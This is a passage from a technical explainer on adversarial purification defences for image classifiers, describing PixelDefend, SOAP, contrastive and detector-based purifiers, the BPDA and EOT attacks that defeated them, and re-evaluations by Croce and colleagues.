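The greedy pass never goes back to change a pixel, so it may not find the most probable image. For example, two neighbouring pixels of a grey image might have received values of 100 and 130, with permitted ranges of 84 to 116 and 114 to 146. If the PixelCNN gives the first pixel a probability of 0.3 of being 90 and 0.2 of being 110, the pass chooses 90. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the second pixel is now likely to be near 90, but its range starts at 114, and the best permitted value might have a probability of only 0.02. The joint probability of the two values is then 0.006. If the pass had chosen 110,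 the second pixel could have been 115 with a probability of, say, 0.2, for a joint probability of 0.04, almost seven times as high.

Song and colleagues report evidence that the greedy pass can miss the most probable image in practice. On the same 10 images, it raised the likelihood much more reliably than L-BFGS-B, but the purified images were still less probable than the clean ones. The attack budget was 8/255 and the radius 16/255, so the ball contained every clean image, and the pass missed the maximum wherever it returned a less probable image than the clean one.

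The order of the pixels also matters, since an early mistake affects all later pixels. Bai, Feng and colleagues prove this in *Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples* for a simplified case in which the pixels follow a joint Gaussian distribution and the clean image is its most probable point. In this case, the greedy search recovers the clean image if and only if it gets the first pixel right.

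Bai and colleagues replaced the row-by-row order with a Hilbert curve, a path along which pixels that are close together are also close together in the image. Under an ordinary PGD attack, accuracy rose from 73% to 75% at a budget of 8/255 and from 56% to 64% at 16/255. The Hilbert version used a PixelCNN with a worse likelihood (3.4 bits per dimension compared with 2.92), so a better model of image probability evidently doesn't always make a better purifier.

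Purifying an image takes as long as generating one. In *Fast Generation for Convolutional Autoregressive Models*, Ramachandran, Paine and colleagues (2017) made PixelCNN++ generation up to 183 times faster by storing intermediate results instead of recomputing them for every pixel. With this method, PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images a second on one graphics card. At that rate, the full test set takes about 46 minutes.

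### Results on CIFAR-10

Song and colleagues tested PixelDefend with ResNet and VGG classifiers, and with adversarially trained ResNets. The table gives the accuracy on clean images and the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks, with a purification radius of 16/255 throughout. Song and colleagues report a separate clean accuracy for each attack budget, and the table uses the one for 8/255.

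| System | Clean | Worst at 2/255 | Worst at 8/255 | Worst at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend | 85% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| Ordinary VGG | 89% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary VGG with PixelDefend | 82% | 80% | 61% | 48% |
| ResNet trained on BIM attacks | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| ResNet trained on FGSM attacks | 91% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
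| The same with PixelDefend | 88% | 81% | 69% | 56% |
| The same with adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 81% | 70% | 56% |

PixelDefend lowered the clean accuracy of both ordinary classifiers by 7 points, but raised the ResNet's accuracy under the worst attack at 8/255 from 0% to 46%. The best result under that attack, 70%, came from combining PixelDefend with a network trained on FGSM attacks, which had 0% accuracy on its own. Song and colleagues suspect that purified images still contain some of the perturbation and that an adversarially trained network tolerates the remainder better. Their main claim, an improvement from 32% to 70%, compares this combination with the best network without PixelDefend. They don't report results for PixelDefend with BIM training, so it is unclear how much more this stronger kind of training would have added.

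With PixelDefend in front of the ordinary ResNet, accuracy at 8/255 was 80% under DeepFool, 78% under Carlini-Wagner, and 46% under FGSM and BIM. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner make small perturbations, which are easier to reverse. After purification, the p-values of their images were barely distinguishable from those of normal images. On images with random noise of 8/255, purification lowered accuracy from 87% to 83%.

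These are transfer attacks in the terms used here, because the attacker computed them on the classifier alone, without accounting for the purifier. Song and colleagues call them white-box because the attacker knows the classifier's parameters. The 70% measures how well PixelDefend removes perturbations designed for an undefended network.

### The adaptive radius

The adaptive version spares clean images by leaving any image below a threshold in bits per dimension unpurified. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 3.2, slightly above the clean average of 3.0. (The main text of the paper has this backwards and sets the radius to zero for images of low probability, but the thresholds in its appendix only make sense the other way round.)

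For the ResNet trained on FGSM attacks, the adaptive radius raised clean accuracy from 88% to 90% and barely changed worst-case accuracy. However, accuracy fell by 4 points under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks at 8/255, probably because some of their small perturbations leave an image probable enough to pass the threshold without being purified.

Song and colleagues used validation data to choose the lowest threshold that did not reduce accuracy under the strongest attack. They admit that this relies on knowledge of the possible attacks, so the adaptive version is not strictly independent of the attack method, although the basic version is meant to be.

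### Why the authors expected PixelDefend to withstand a direct attack

An attacker who knows about PixelDefend would look for an image that still gets the wrong label after purification. Song and colleagues gave three reasons to think such images are hard to find.

The PixelDefend paper tested an attack on its own defense by writing out the whole purification as one long differentiable network and running BIM on it together with the classifier. The network was so deep that the gradients nearly vanished before reaching the input, and the attacked images came out identical to the originals. The attempt took about 10 hours for 100 images, and none of them fooled the system.

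The PixelDefend paper also cites the failure of L-BFGS-B. It argues that if gradients cannot find a more probable image in the ball, a gradient-based attack on the whole system should struggle too.

The PixelCNN and the classifier have separate parameters and are trained separately. Song and colleagues therefore expected the changes that make an image more probable to correlate little with those that cause a wrong label, which would make it hard to fool both networks at once.

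The failures of BIM and L-BFGS-B show only that certain gradients are of little use. Images that survive purification with a wrong label could still exist, and an attacker could look for them without differentiating through the purifier or solving its optimisation problem. The independence of the two networks affects whether such images exist, but Song and colleagues did not measure the correlation. They presented all this as a reason for confidence rather than proof, promised to publish their code and invited others to attack PixelDefend. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and reduced its accuracy to 9%.

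## How does an attacker who knows the purifier get through it?

A white-box attacker can run the purifier on any image but often can't get a useful gradient through it. Athalye and colleagues broke PixelDefend without that gradient, and later attacks on purifiers have built on their method.

### Why a search inside the defence spoils the gradient

Write g for the purifier, so that the system labels a received image z as f(g(z)). The attacker needs an image z within ε_a of the clean image x that gets a wrong label after purification. To find one with PGD, the attacker must know how the loss changes with z. By the chain rule, the gradient is

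J(z)ᵀ · ∇L(f(x*), y), where x* = g(z)

The factor ∇L is the classifier's gradient at the purified image, computed by ordinary backpropagation. J is the purifier's Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how each pixel of the purified image changes with a tiny change in each pixel of the received one.

Athalye and colleagues say that a defence has obfuscated gradients if its design makes the gradient useless to an attacker, and they found three causes. The defence can contain operations whose derivatives are missing or misleading ("shattered" gradients). It can draw random numbers, so that a gradient computed for one draw is wrong for the next. Or it can run a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

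A search within a ball can have all three problems. Many purifiers start from a random point or add noise. The Jacobian of a multi-step search is the product of one matrix per step, so if each step halves the gradient, 40 steps leave less than a trillionth of it. Taking signs, projecting and choosing a "best" value produce the misleading derivatives.

The PixelDefend example from the previous section shows how a derivative can mislead. A received value of 100 became 97 because the PixelCNN's most probable value, 120, lay outside the permitted range, which ended at 116. If the attacker raises the received value to 101, 102 or 103, the result is still 97, so the derivative is zero and PGD gets no information from this pixel. At 104, however, the range extends to 120 and the purified pixel jumps from 97 to 120, so a change of 4 levels in the received value moves the classifier's input by 23.

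The attacker therefore had influence despite the zero gradient, but small changes failed to reveal it. A defence has no adversarial examples only if it gives the right label for every image in the attack ball. Obfuscating the gradients may leave as many adversarial examples as before, and an attacker can find them by searching in another way.

Some test results suggest that an attack has failed because of its gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five:

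- a single gradient step does more damage than many steps
- an attack without access to the network does more damage than one with access
- random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful
- an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified

The last result can't be genuine, because an attacker with no limit could submit a picture of something else. Song and colleagues' attack on the whole of PixelDefend returned the original images unchanged, which is an even clearer sign that a result isn't genuine.

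### Using the classifier's gradient instead

The method that broke PixelDefend is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the real defence forwards but replaces the troublesome part with a simple differentiable function when computing gradients. For a purifier, the simplest replacement is the identity, the function that returns its input. If the purified image is close to the received one, then g(z) ≈ z, and the Jacobian of the identity leaves any gradient it multiplies unchanged. The chain rule above becomes

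∇L(f(g(z)), y) ≈ ∇L(f(x*), y), where x* = g(z)

In words, the attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and treats it as the gradient at the received image. Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the purifier on the current attacked image z to get x*.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at x*.
3. Move z, not x*, along the signs of that gradient, and clip the result to the attack ball around x.

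In the earlier PGD example, the clean image was (100, 150, 200), the budget was 8 and the attack had reached (107, 149, 195). The next step followed the gradient there, which raised the third pixel and gave (108, 147, 197). Suppose a purifier turns (107, 149, 195) into (101, 152, 199), where the classifier's gradient is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). BPDA uses this gradient to update the unpurified image, so it lowers the third pixel instead. Steps of 2 give (109, 147, 193), and clipping to the budget gives (108, 147, 193).

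The attacker must keep the real purifier in the forward pass. Replacing it with the identity in both the forward and backward passes leaves only a transfer attack on the classifier, which Athalye and colleagues found completely ineffective against PixelDefend. They also warn that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step uses an approximate gradient. Their attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps.

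The ball constraint helps the attacker because it keeps the purified image within ε_d of the received image z. If the purifier starts at z and takes fixed-size steps along gradient signs, its derivative is exactly the identity almost everywhere. Each purified pixel either equals the received value plus some fixed steps up or down, or lies at the edge of a ball that moves with z. A tiny change to a received pixel therefore carries over in full, unless the purified value is clipped at 0 or 255 or the change flips the direction of a step.

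Closeness does not guarantee that BPDA will work, though. By the triangle inequality, when the attacker changes z, the change in the purified image can differ from the attacker's change by up to 2ε_d. If the radius is small, the purified image has to follow the attacker's changes. With a radius of 16/255 and a budget of 8/255, the difference can reach 32 levels, while the attacker can move a pixel by at most 16 levels, from one end of its range to the other. A perfect purifier could therefore return the clean image every time without leaving the ball, and BPDA would fail because no attack within the budget could change the output. But BPDA could also fail against an imperfect purifier whose output depends on z in a complicated way.

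Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, measured how much a poor gradient approximation can weaken an attack. They attacked a defence that applies random transformations, such as blurring and cropping, to photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They used only differentiable transformations so that they could also compute exact gradients. With perturbations of up to 16/255, accuracy fell from 87% to 26% when the attack used exact gradients, but only to 41% when it approximated the transformations by the identity. Accuracy stayed at 65% when the attack mostly used networks trained to imitate the transformations. One reason is that these small networks couldn't reproduce a crop, which moves pixels a long way. A crop can also move an image outside the L_p ball that a ball search stays within, so the identity should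 approximate a ball search better than it approximated this defence.

### What happened to PixelDefend

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to attack PixelDefend in front of a classifier with 95% clean accuracy. With an L_infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), they reduced the accuracy to 9%. Song and colleagues had reported 46% for an ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend under transfer attacks at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used a different classifier and an available PixelCNN++, whose output they converted to 256 probabilities. The 37-point gap is too large to attribute confidently to these differences, especially since their attack ran the purifier at every step and the earlier transfer attacks ignored it.

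The attack also answers each of the reasons that Song and colleagues gave for expecting PixelDefend to hold.

BPDA doesn't unroll the purifier, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that defeated PixelDefend's own unrolled attack. It runs the purifier forward once per step for each image, so attacking 100 images for 100 steps takes 10,000 purifications. At PixelDefend's reported speed, that is about 46 minutes, compared with 10 hours for the unrolled attack. Running 1,000 steps on the same images would take nearly 8 hours.

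A standard optimiser fails to find more probable images, but this doesn't protect PixelDefend either. PixelDefend's greedy pass solves that search problem approximately, and the attacker only needs to see its output.

The attacker only needs an image that the classifier gets wrong after PixelDefend purifies it. The image can be improbable under the PixelCNN before purification, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the two networks separately. Accuracy under the attack was 9%, which means such an image existed within the budget for most of the test set, despite any independence between the networks.

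Song and colleagues got PixelDefend's best published result, 70%, by combining it with a network adversarially trained on single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues combined PixelDefend with the stronger PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues and found no more robustness than the trained classifier had alone, which was 47% in their tests. They did not report results for Song and colleagues' combination, but their finding still weakens the case that a purifier and a robust classifier strengthen each other.

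Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven, including PixelDefend, relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

### Random purifiers

If a purifier draws random numbers, a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore attacks the average over draws. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker purifies the same image several times, computes a gradient each time and steps along the mean.

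Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 0.1 over all draws but varies with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is bell-shaped, a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. The mean of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time, but takes 100 times the computation. The attacker has to balance the number of draws per step against the number of steps. Croce and colleagues used between 4 and 200 draws per step in their tests.

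EOT can work by sampling only some of the possible random choices. The inventors of a defence that randomly resizes and pads images considered an attack over a larger set of random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled from those choices and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defence gave a wrong label in all ten trials.

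A standard EOT attack can still be too weak. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a randomised defence to be as robust as possible, and it kept 71% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs under ordinary EOT. A new attack with a different loss and optimiser reduced that to 6%. On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered accuracy only from 34% to 30%. They attribute the difference between attacks to how much the gradients vary between random draws. AutoAttack combined with EOT was weaker than both, leaving 85% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs and 61% on CIFAR-10.

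### Long searches

BPDA with the identity uses only the final purified image, which Croce and colleagues note can make it weak against a purifier that takes many steps. They therefore tried averaging the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images of the search, to push the whole path towards a wrong label and keep the purifier from ending on a correctly labelled image. With 1,000 steps, this attack reduced the accuracy of Shi and colleagues' self-supervised purifier to 3.7%.

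If every step of the purifier has a useful derivative, the attacker can instead compute exact gradients. The usual obstacle is memory, since backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every step. Checkpointing gives the same gradient with less memory by repeating some of the work. For a search of 100 steps, the attacker stores the image after every tenth step, then goes backwards one block at a time, recomputing the ten steps in each block. The computer then holds 10 images and the details of 10 steps at a time, instead of the details of all 100. The recomputation takes roughly as long as one extra forward run. DiffAttack, an attack on diffusion purifiers, works through the purifier in segments to save memory.

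A gradient that looks exact can be a coarse approximation. *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) shows this for the evaluation of DiffPure, a diffusion purifier. DiffPure's original code computes the gradient of the whole denoising process with one call to an adjoint solver, which works backwards through a differential equation without storing every step. When Yeh and colleagues called the solver separately for each of the 100 steps, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 76.6% to 64.1%, a difference of 8 images out of 64. On ImageNet, it fell from 46.9% to 28.1%.

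### Attacks that avoid the purifier's gradient

A transfer attack from the static model is the weakest reasonable test, but it takes little compute and doesn't use the purifier's bad gradients. If it does more damage than the adaptive attack, something is wrong with the adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues also transferred attacks from a shortened version of a purifier. They computed the perturbation against a version with 5 search steps and tested it on the full version with 20.

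Decision-based attacks adjust an image using only the label returned for each query, so flat gradients and misleading confidence values don't affect them. Croce and colleagues used RayS, a decision-based attack for L_infinity budgets, with 10,000 queries per image. One purifier with a reported accuracy of 79.2% had an accuracy of 66.6% under RayS, the same as the static model. The attack is slow because each query runs the purifier. Since it uses only labels, its failure to find an adversarial image is weak evidence that none exists.

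Transfer attacks can overstate a purifier's robustness, and this has inflated several published results. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the classifier already gets it wrong or if no attack succeeds, and most attacks fail on a robust static model. Suppose such a model labels 850 of 1,000 clean images correctly and 600 of them under attack. AutoAttack changes 250 images and returns the other 750 unchanged, so a purifier given this set is tested mostly on clean images. The 600 correctly labeled images that no attack changed are easy, and many of the 250 altered ones lie just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance may restore the right label. A purifier with no real benefit can therefore appear to raise accuracy above 60%.

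Croce and colleagues measured this effect on a defence that adds an iterative layer to an adversarially trained network. The static network had 53.9% robust accuracy, and the defence appeared to reach 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack. When they instead transferred the perturbation that raised the loss most for each image, whether or not it had fooled the static network, the defence's accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the static network's. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) claimed first place on the CIFAR-10 AutoAttack leaderboard for a purifier, but Croce and colleagues found that most of the transferred images in that evaluation were clean too.

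### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences that run an iterative computation at test time. Seven purify the image, and the other two change the network's internal activations. They tested on CIFAR-10, mostly with 1,000 images, and used an L_infinity budget of 8/255 for all but one defence, which they tested at 2/255. The attacker had white-box access. Most attacks used APGD, a variant of PGD, with several losses, and five of the nine relied on BPDA.

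Their most useful design choice was to also measure the robust accuracy of the static model, which is the classifier without the purifier. Many purifier papers start from an adversarially trained classifier, so a high robust accuracy may come entirely from the classifier. The purifier contributes only the difference between the two accuracies.

All nine published figures were too high, by about 5 to 52 percentage points. Five defences used a static model that was already robust; one made no difference and four lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The remaining four defences started from static models with less than 8% robust accuracy and raised it by 3.7 to 33.7 points, but the best of them reached only 33.7%.

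There is less evidence that purifiers weaken robust classifiers than that they fail to help them. On 1,000 images, a loss of 1 point is only 10 images, and for one defence Croce and colleagues had to process fewer images at a time, which may have hurt it. The gain from 0% to 33.7% shows that a purifier can help an undefended classifier, at least against the attacks tried so far, though it helps less than adversarial training does.

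They condensed their experience into six recommendations, which extend the general guidance of Carlini and colleagues:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model and from other models, and include perturbations that raised the loss without fooling the model they came from.
2. Use black-box attacks, such as RayS or the score-based Square attack, to check that the defence is more robust than its static model.
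3. Attack the full defence with strong white-box methods, using several losses and restarts.
4. If gradients fail, try BPDA with different approximations, including the identity and the intermediate images.
5. If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random seed.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and expect it to beat the attacks that ignore the defence.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend combining results image by image, counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack tried. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but succeed on partly different images, the combined accuracy is below 60%, and reporting either attack's result alone would overstate the defence's robustness.

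For comparison, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the large network of Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The runner-up adds an operator called MeanSparse to the same model. Its robust accuracy is 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but only 73.1% under APGD with BPDA. Obfuscated gradients can therefore distort comparisons even when a defence does not search at test time.

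A purifier in front of a smaller classifier can be useful without reaching 73.7%, since the leading network was expensive to train. But to show that it beats adversarial training in general, a purifier has to exceed that figure under an attack aimed at the whole system. A purifier in front of the leading network would have to raise that figure to be useful.

### Does a slow attack count as protection?

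Attacking a purifier takes a lot of computation because every attack step runs it at least once, and EOT multiplies the number of runs. Croce and colleagues suggested that this could become a strength of purifiers if the defender's extra computation forced the attacker to do even more.

Yeh and colleagues took up the idea and built a purifier with two diffusion paths, partly to slow adaptive attacks. An attack with BPDA and EOT took 593 seconds per image against DiffPure and 6,881 against their purifier, while robust accuracy was almost the same, at 80.9% and 81.3%. PGD with EOT, a stronger attack, took 3,633 seconds against DiffPure and 22,722 against theirs, with robust accuracy of 46.9% and 53.1%. They argue that an attacker who wants to save time must use fewer steps or fewer draws, which weakens the attack, and that a defender can add more paths to slow attacks further.

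Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument. They write that if two defences are equally robust but one takes one second to attack and the other takes ten, "the robustness *has not increased*". They consider it meaningless to limit the attacker's computing power artificially. They are right under the definition of robust accuracy used here, because it depends on whether an image within the budget gets the wrong label, however long that image takes to find.

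Claiming robustness because real attackers have limited time changes the threat model, and the claim needs a stated time limit and evidence that no faster attack works. The running time of known attacks is not enough evidence. The failed attack on the unrolled PixelDefend took 6 minutes per image, and BPDA then made the unrolling unnecessary. Yeh and colleagues report 93.8% accuracy under DiffAttack, but they attribute it to the attack following only one of their defense's two paths, so an attack adapted to both could be more effective. They acknowledge that they may overestimate robustness because their gradients are approximate.

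Making the purifier slower doesn't help the defender much either. If purification takes twice as long, an attack with the same number of steps and draws also takes about twice as long, so the ratio stays the same. In cryptography, by contrast, a slightly longer key adds little work for its owner and can multiply the work of someone trying every key. The defender also has to purify every image that arrives, while the attacker spends time only on the images worth attacking, and 6,881 seconds for one of them is less than two hours.

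## Can a self-supervised or learned score guide the search?

PixelDefend searches for a probable image, but an image's probability is only loosely related to whether the classifier errs. Three purifiers from 2021 use a score more closely related to the classifier, the loss of a second task that relies on the classifier's internal features. Shi and colleagues introduced SOAP (Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification). *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, by Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, uses a loss that compares images with each other. *AID-Purifier*, by Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), trains a detector of attacks and searches for an image that the detector classifies as clean.

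### Why a second task might reveal an attack

A neural network turns an image into features, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute, and bases its label on the last of them. An attack pushes these features away from the correct class. If another task uses the same features, an attack aimed only at the classifier will probably disrupt that task too. If that task needs no label, the defender can compute its loss and search the ball for an image that lowers it.

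Self-supervised tasks have this property because the right answer comes from the image itself. In rotation prediction, for example, the defender rotates four copies of the image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so it already knows the right answers when a small network predicts each copy's rotation from its features.

SOAP trains the classifier and the second task together by minimising

L_cls + α · L_aux

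where L_cls is the classification loss, L_aux is the loss of the second (auxiliary) task and α sets the balance between them. At test time the parameters stay fixed, and the purifier minimises L_aux over the images in the ball. Shi and colleagues assume that a large L_aux often implies a large L_cls, so that reducing one should reduce the other.

There is good evidence that ordinary attacks raise the auxiliary loss. Shi and colleagues found this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their purifier lowered the average loss to about the level of clean images. Mao and colleagues found the same for their own loss, even though the attacker had not targeted it. The defence also requires that lowering the auxiliary loss restores the correct label, which is harder to establish.

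### Agreement between two views of an image

SOAP's best results on CIFAR-10 came from a task called label consistency, which checks whether the classifier gives similar outputs for two versions of the same image:

L_aux = ‖F(a₁(x)) − F(a₂(x))‖₂²

F(x) is the list of the classifier's raw class scores, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. At test time, a₁ leaves the image unchanged, so every pixel affects the loss, and a₂ flips and crops the image.

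Suppose the only two classes are cat and dog, and an attacker has altered a picture of a cat. The classifier's scores for (cat, dog) are (1, 4) on the received image and (3, 1) on a flipped crop of it. The scores differ because the perturbation in the flipped crop no longer lines up with the features it was designed to disrupt. The loss is 2² + 3² = 13. The search changes the pixels to bring the two outputs closer, and it succeeds if cat ends up with the higher score in both.

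The solver takes five steps at each of eleven radii and keeps the smallest radius that gives the lowest loss. Each step processes two versions of the image, so the search takes 5 × 11 × 2 = 110 forward and backward passes through the network, plus one forward pass to classify the result. Shi and colleagues describe the extra computation per image as practically negligible, but Croce and colleagues measured an inference time 518 times that of the static model.

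Under attacks on the classifier alone, SOAP with a ResNet-18 reached 51.0% accuracy against a single gradient step (FGSM) and 51.4% against 20 steps of PGD. The same jointly trained network without purification scored 22.8% and 0.15%. Joint training helped somewhat against FGSM, the weaker attack, but nearly all of the accuracy under PGD came from the search. With purification, FGSM lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD did, which is a warning sign of an unreliable test.

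Croce and colleagues first repeated the FGSM test on the published model and got 54.5% accuracy, close to the original figure. They then attacked the whole system with 1,000 steps of APGD, using BPDA to approximate the purifier's gradients, and accuracy fell to 3.7%, compared with 0% for the static model.

Their attack averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images of the search instead of only using the final one. The final image's gradient is reliable only for changes to the received image that are much smaller than an attacker's steps. SOAP moves each pixel by a full 4/255 in a direction that depends on the sign of a gradient, then chooses among eleven radii. One attack step may flip some signs or change which radius gives the lowest loss. The purifier then returns a different image, and the gradient from the old one may be misleading.

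For example, suppose the gradients for one pixel at the five images in the search are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. Plain BPDA uses the last value and lowers the pixel. The modified attack uses the average, 0.16, and raises the pixel, which increases the loss at four of the five images. Croce and colleagues don't report a result for the final image alone, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from averaging and how much from running 1,000 steps.

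### Telling an image from other images

Mao and colleagues left an existing classifier unchanged and trained a small two-layer network on top of its last features, using clean images only. Their task is contrastive, meaning that the network should give similar outputs for different views of the same image and dissimilar outputs for views of different images. The views are random crops and random changes of colour. For two views i and j of the same image, the loss is

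−log [ exp(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

where z_i is the network's output for view i, cos is the cosine similarity (1 for outputs that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) and τ is a constant, 0.2 in their experiments. The sum covers the matching view and the views of other images.

Suppose the matching view has a similarity of 0.9 and 100 views of other images each have 0.1. The matching view contributes exp(4.5) ≈ 90 to the sum and the others about 165 in total, so the loss is −log(90/255) ≈ 1.04. If an attack lowers the similarity of the matching view to 0.6, its contribution falls to about 20 and the loss rises to about 2.22. The purifier then searches for an image with a lower loss. It starts from a random point near the received image and takes 40 gradient steps within a ball whose radius is twice the attack budget, or 16/255 in the standard test.

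Mao and colleagues added this search to six adversarially trained classifiers. The best of them had also trained on unlabelled images, and the search raised its accuracy under a 200-step Carlini-Wagner attack from 60.9% to 63.8%. The 63.8% was the lowest of their five results for the purified system, and every attack targeted only the classifier. The search also raised the accuracy of an ordinary, non-robust network from 0% to 34.4%.

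When Croce and colleagues attacked the full system with BPDA and 16 random draws per step, its accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the static model. Fixing the random numbers lowered the system's accuracy further, to 56.4%, so part of its resistance came from randomness rather than the repair.

The re-test used a smaller batch than the original, which could matter because the released code takes the "other images" in the loss from the batch that the system is processing. Croce and colleagues ran everything on a single graphics card and had to reduce the batch from 512 images to 50, which gave the purifier fewer images for comparison. The smaller batch made little difference under transfer attacks, where they measured 63.9% accuracy against the published 63.8%. It could still have lowered accuracy under the adaptive attack, and a gap of one point is too small to show that the purifier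 does harm. However, the reported gain of about 3 points disappeared in the re-test.

An attacker who controls every image in the batch can also influence the comparison. To check whether this was unfair to the defence, Croce and colleagues wrote their own version with separate comparison images that the attacker could not see or change. This version didn't improve on the static model, even under transfer attacks. Their implementation may have been flawed, but if the structure of a single image were enough to reverse an attack, as the paper's title suggests, unaltered comparison images should have worked at least as well as attacked ones.

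### Using an attack detector as the score

Hwang and colleagues also kept the classifier fixed. They added a discriminator that uses features from an early layer and a late layer of the classifier to estimate the probability that an attacker has altered the image. They expected the relation between early and late features to differ between clean and attacked images because a perturbation grows as it passes through the network. They trained the discriminator on clean images and PGD attacks on them. Its score is therefore learned but not self-supervised, and it depends on the defender having suitable examples of attacks.

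A detector trained only on clean images and full-strength attacks might give a poor gradient for anything in between, so Hwang and colleagues trained theirs on mixtures of the two. On CIFAR-10, they multiplied each perturbation by 1.5, kept a random fraction of the result, and trained the detector to output that fraction. For example, a pixel perturbation of 8 levels becomes 12, and a fraction of one half reduces it to 6, with a target output of 0.5. The detector's output should then fall gradually as the search removes the perturbation.

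Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card. The purifier takes ten sign steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Croce and colleagues measured its inference time at 40 times that of the static model.

The search has an obvious weakness: an attacker would also use PGD to lower the detector's output. The output falls if the search removes the perturbation, but it may also fall if the search adds a new one that the detector misses. Hwang and colleagues accept that purified images can lie outside the distribution of natural images, and present this as an advantage because it makes AID-Purifier complementary to PixelDefend. On CIFAR-10, though, when the classifier had no adversarial training, AID-Purifier had only 1.35% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 29.4% for PixelDefend in the same tests.

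They therefore recommend it mainly as an addition to robust classifiers. With a classifier trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 52.7%. In the re-test, the purified system reached 56.0% under attacks on the classifier alone, but an attack on the whole system lowered this to 43.8%, below the static model's 49.3%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the purified system scored 18.2% and the static model 23.3%.

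The table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10 with an L_infinity budget of 8/255. The second column of figures shows how well Croce and colleagues could reproduce the original type of evaluation, and the third and fourth are from the same adaptive re-test.

| Purifier | Reported | Transfer attack, repeated | Adaptive attack | Static model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP, label consistency | 51.0% | 54.5% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
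| Contrastive loss | 63.8% | 63.9% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.7% | 56.0% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |

AID-Purifier did better on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, at a budget of 12/255. Its robust accuracy under the adaptive attack was 29.1%, compared with 10.5% for the static model. A longer attack, with 1,000 steps and 10 restarts, reduced AID-Purifier's accuracy to 25.0%, still a clear gain.

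However, the static model in that comparison was unusually poor, labelling only 67.4% of clean images correctly. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can give 86% clean and over 40% robust accuracy on this dataset. Hwang and colleagues report that adding the purifier raised clean accuracy to 89.2%. Clean images contain no attack to undo, so the search must have been compensating for some other fault in the classifier. Replacing the classifier would have fixed that fault and given higher robust accuracy, without a search at test time.

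### Does a low score mean a correct label?

In the cat example, the two views gave scores of (1, 4) and (3, 1), and the search succeeded if both moved to (3, 1). But the loss is also zero if both move to (1, 4), in which case the classifier confidently labels the image a dog. Label consistency measures only whether the two outputs agree, not whether they are correct, so an attacker can push the search towards agreement on the wrong class.

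The other tasks leave similar room for error. A network can recognise that an image is upright whether its features resemble those of a cat or a dog. Views of an image can match each other and differ from all other images even when their features fall in the wrong class. A detector's output can be low for a misclassified image, particularly if the search altered the image to lower that output.

Mao and colleagues argue theoretically that the repair must help. They assume that, given the attacked image, the correct answer to the self-supervised task carries additional information about the class. They then use Fano's inequality, which relates information to the lowest possible error rate, to show that the upper bound on accuracy rises. But a higher upper bound doesn't imply higher accuracy. The assumption is also doubtful for a purifier, which computes its output from the received image, fixed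 networks and unrelated images. The purified image therefore can't contain more information about the true class than the received image did. At best, the search makes the existing information easier for the classifier to use.

Their measurements of the features suggest that "reversal" is too strong a word even when the purifier succeeds. For images that the system labelled correctly after purification, the search reduced the distance to the clean image's features by only about 10% on average. The features had crossed back over a decision boundary without returning to where they started. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly reports that other kinds of purifier, including filters, image compression and diffusion models, often smooth or redirect a perturbation but rarely restore the network's original response. A partial reversal can be enough to get the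 label right, but it may leave less margin against an attacker who plans for the defence.

### An attacker who accounts for both tasks

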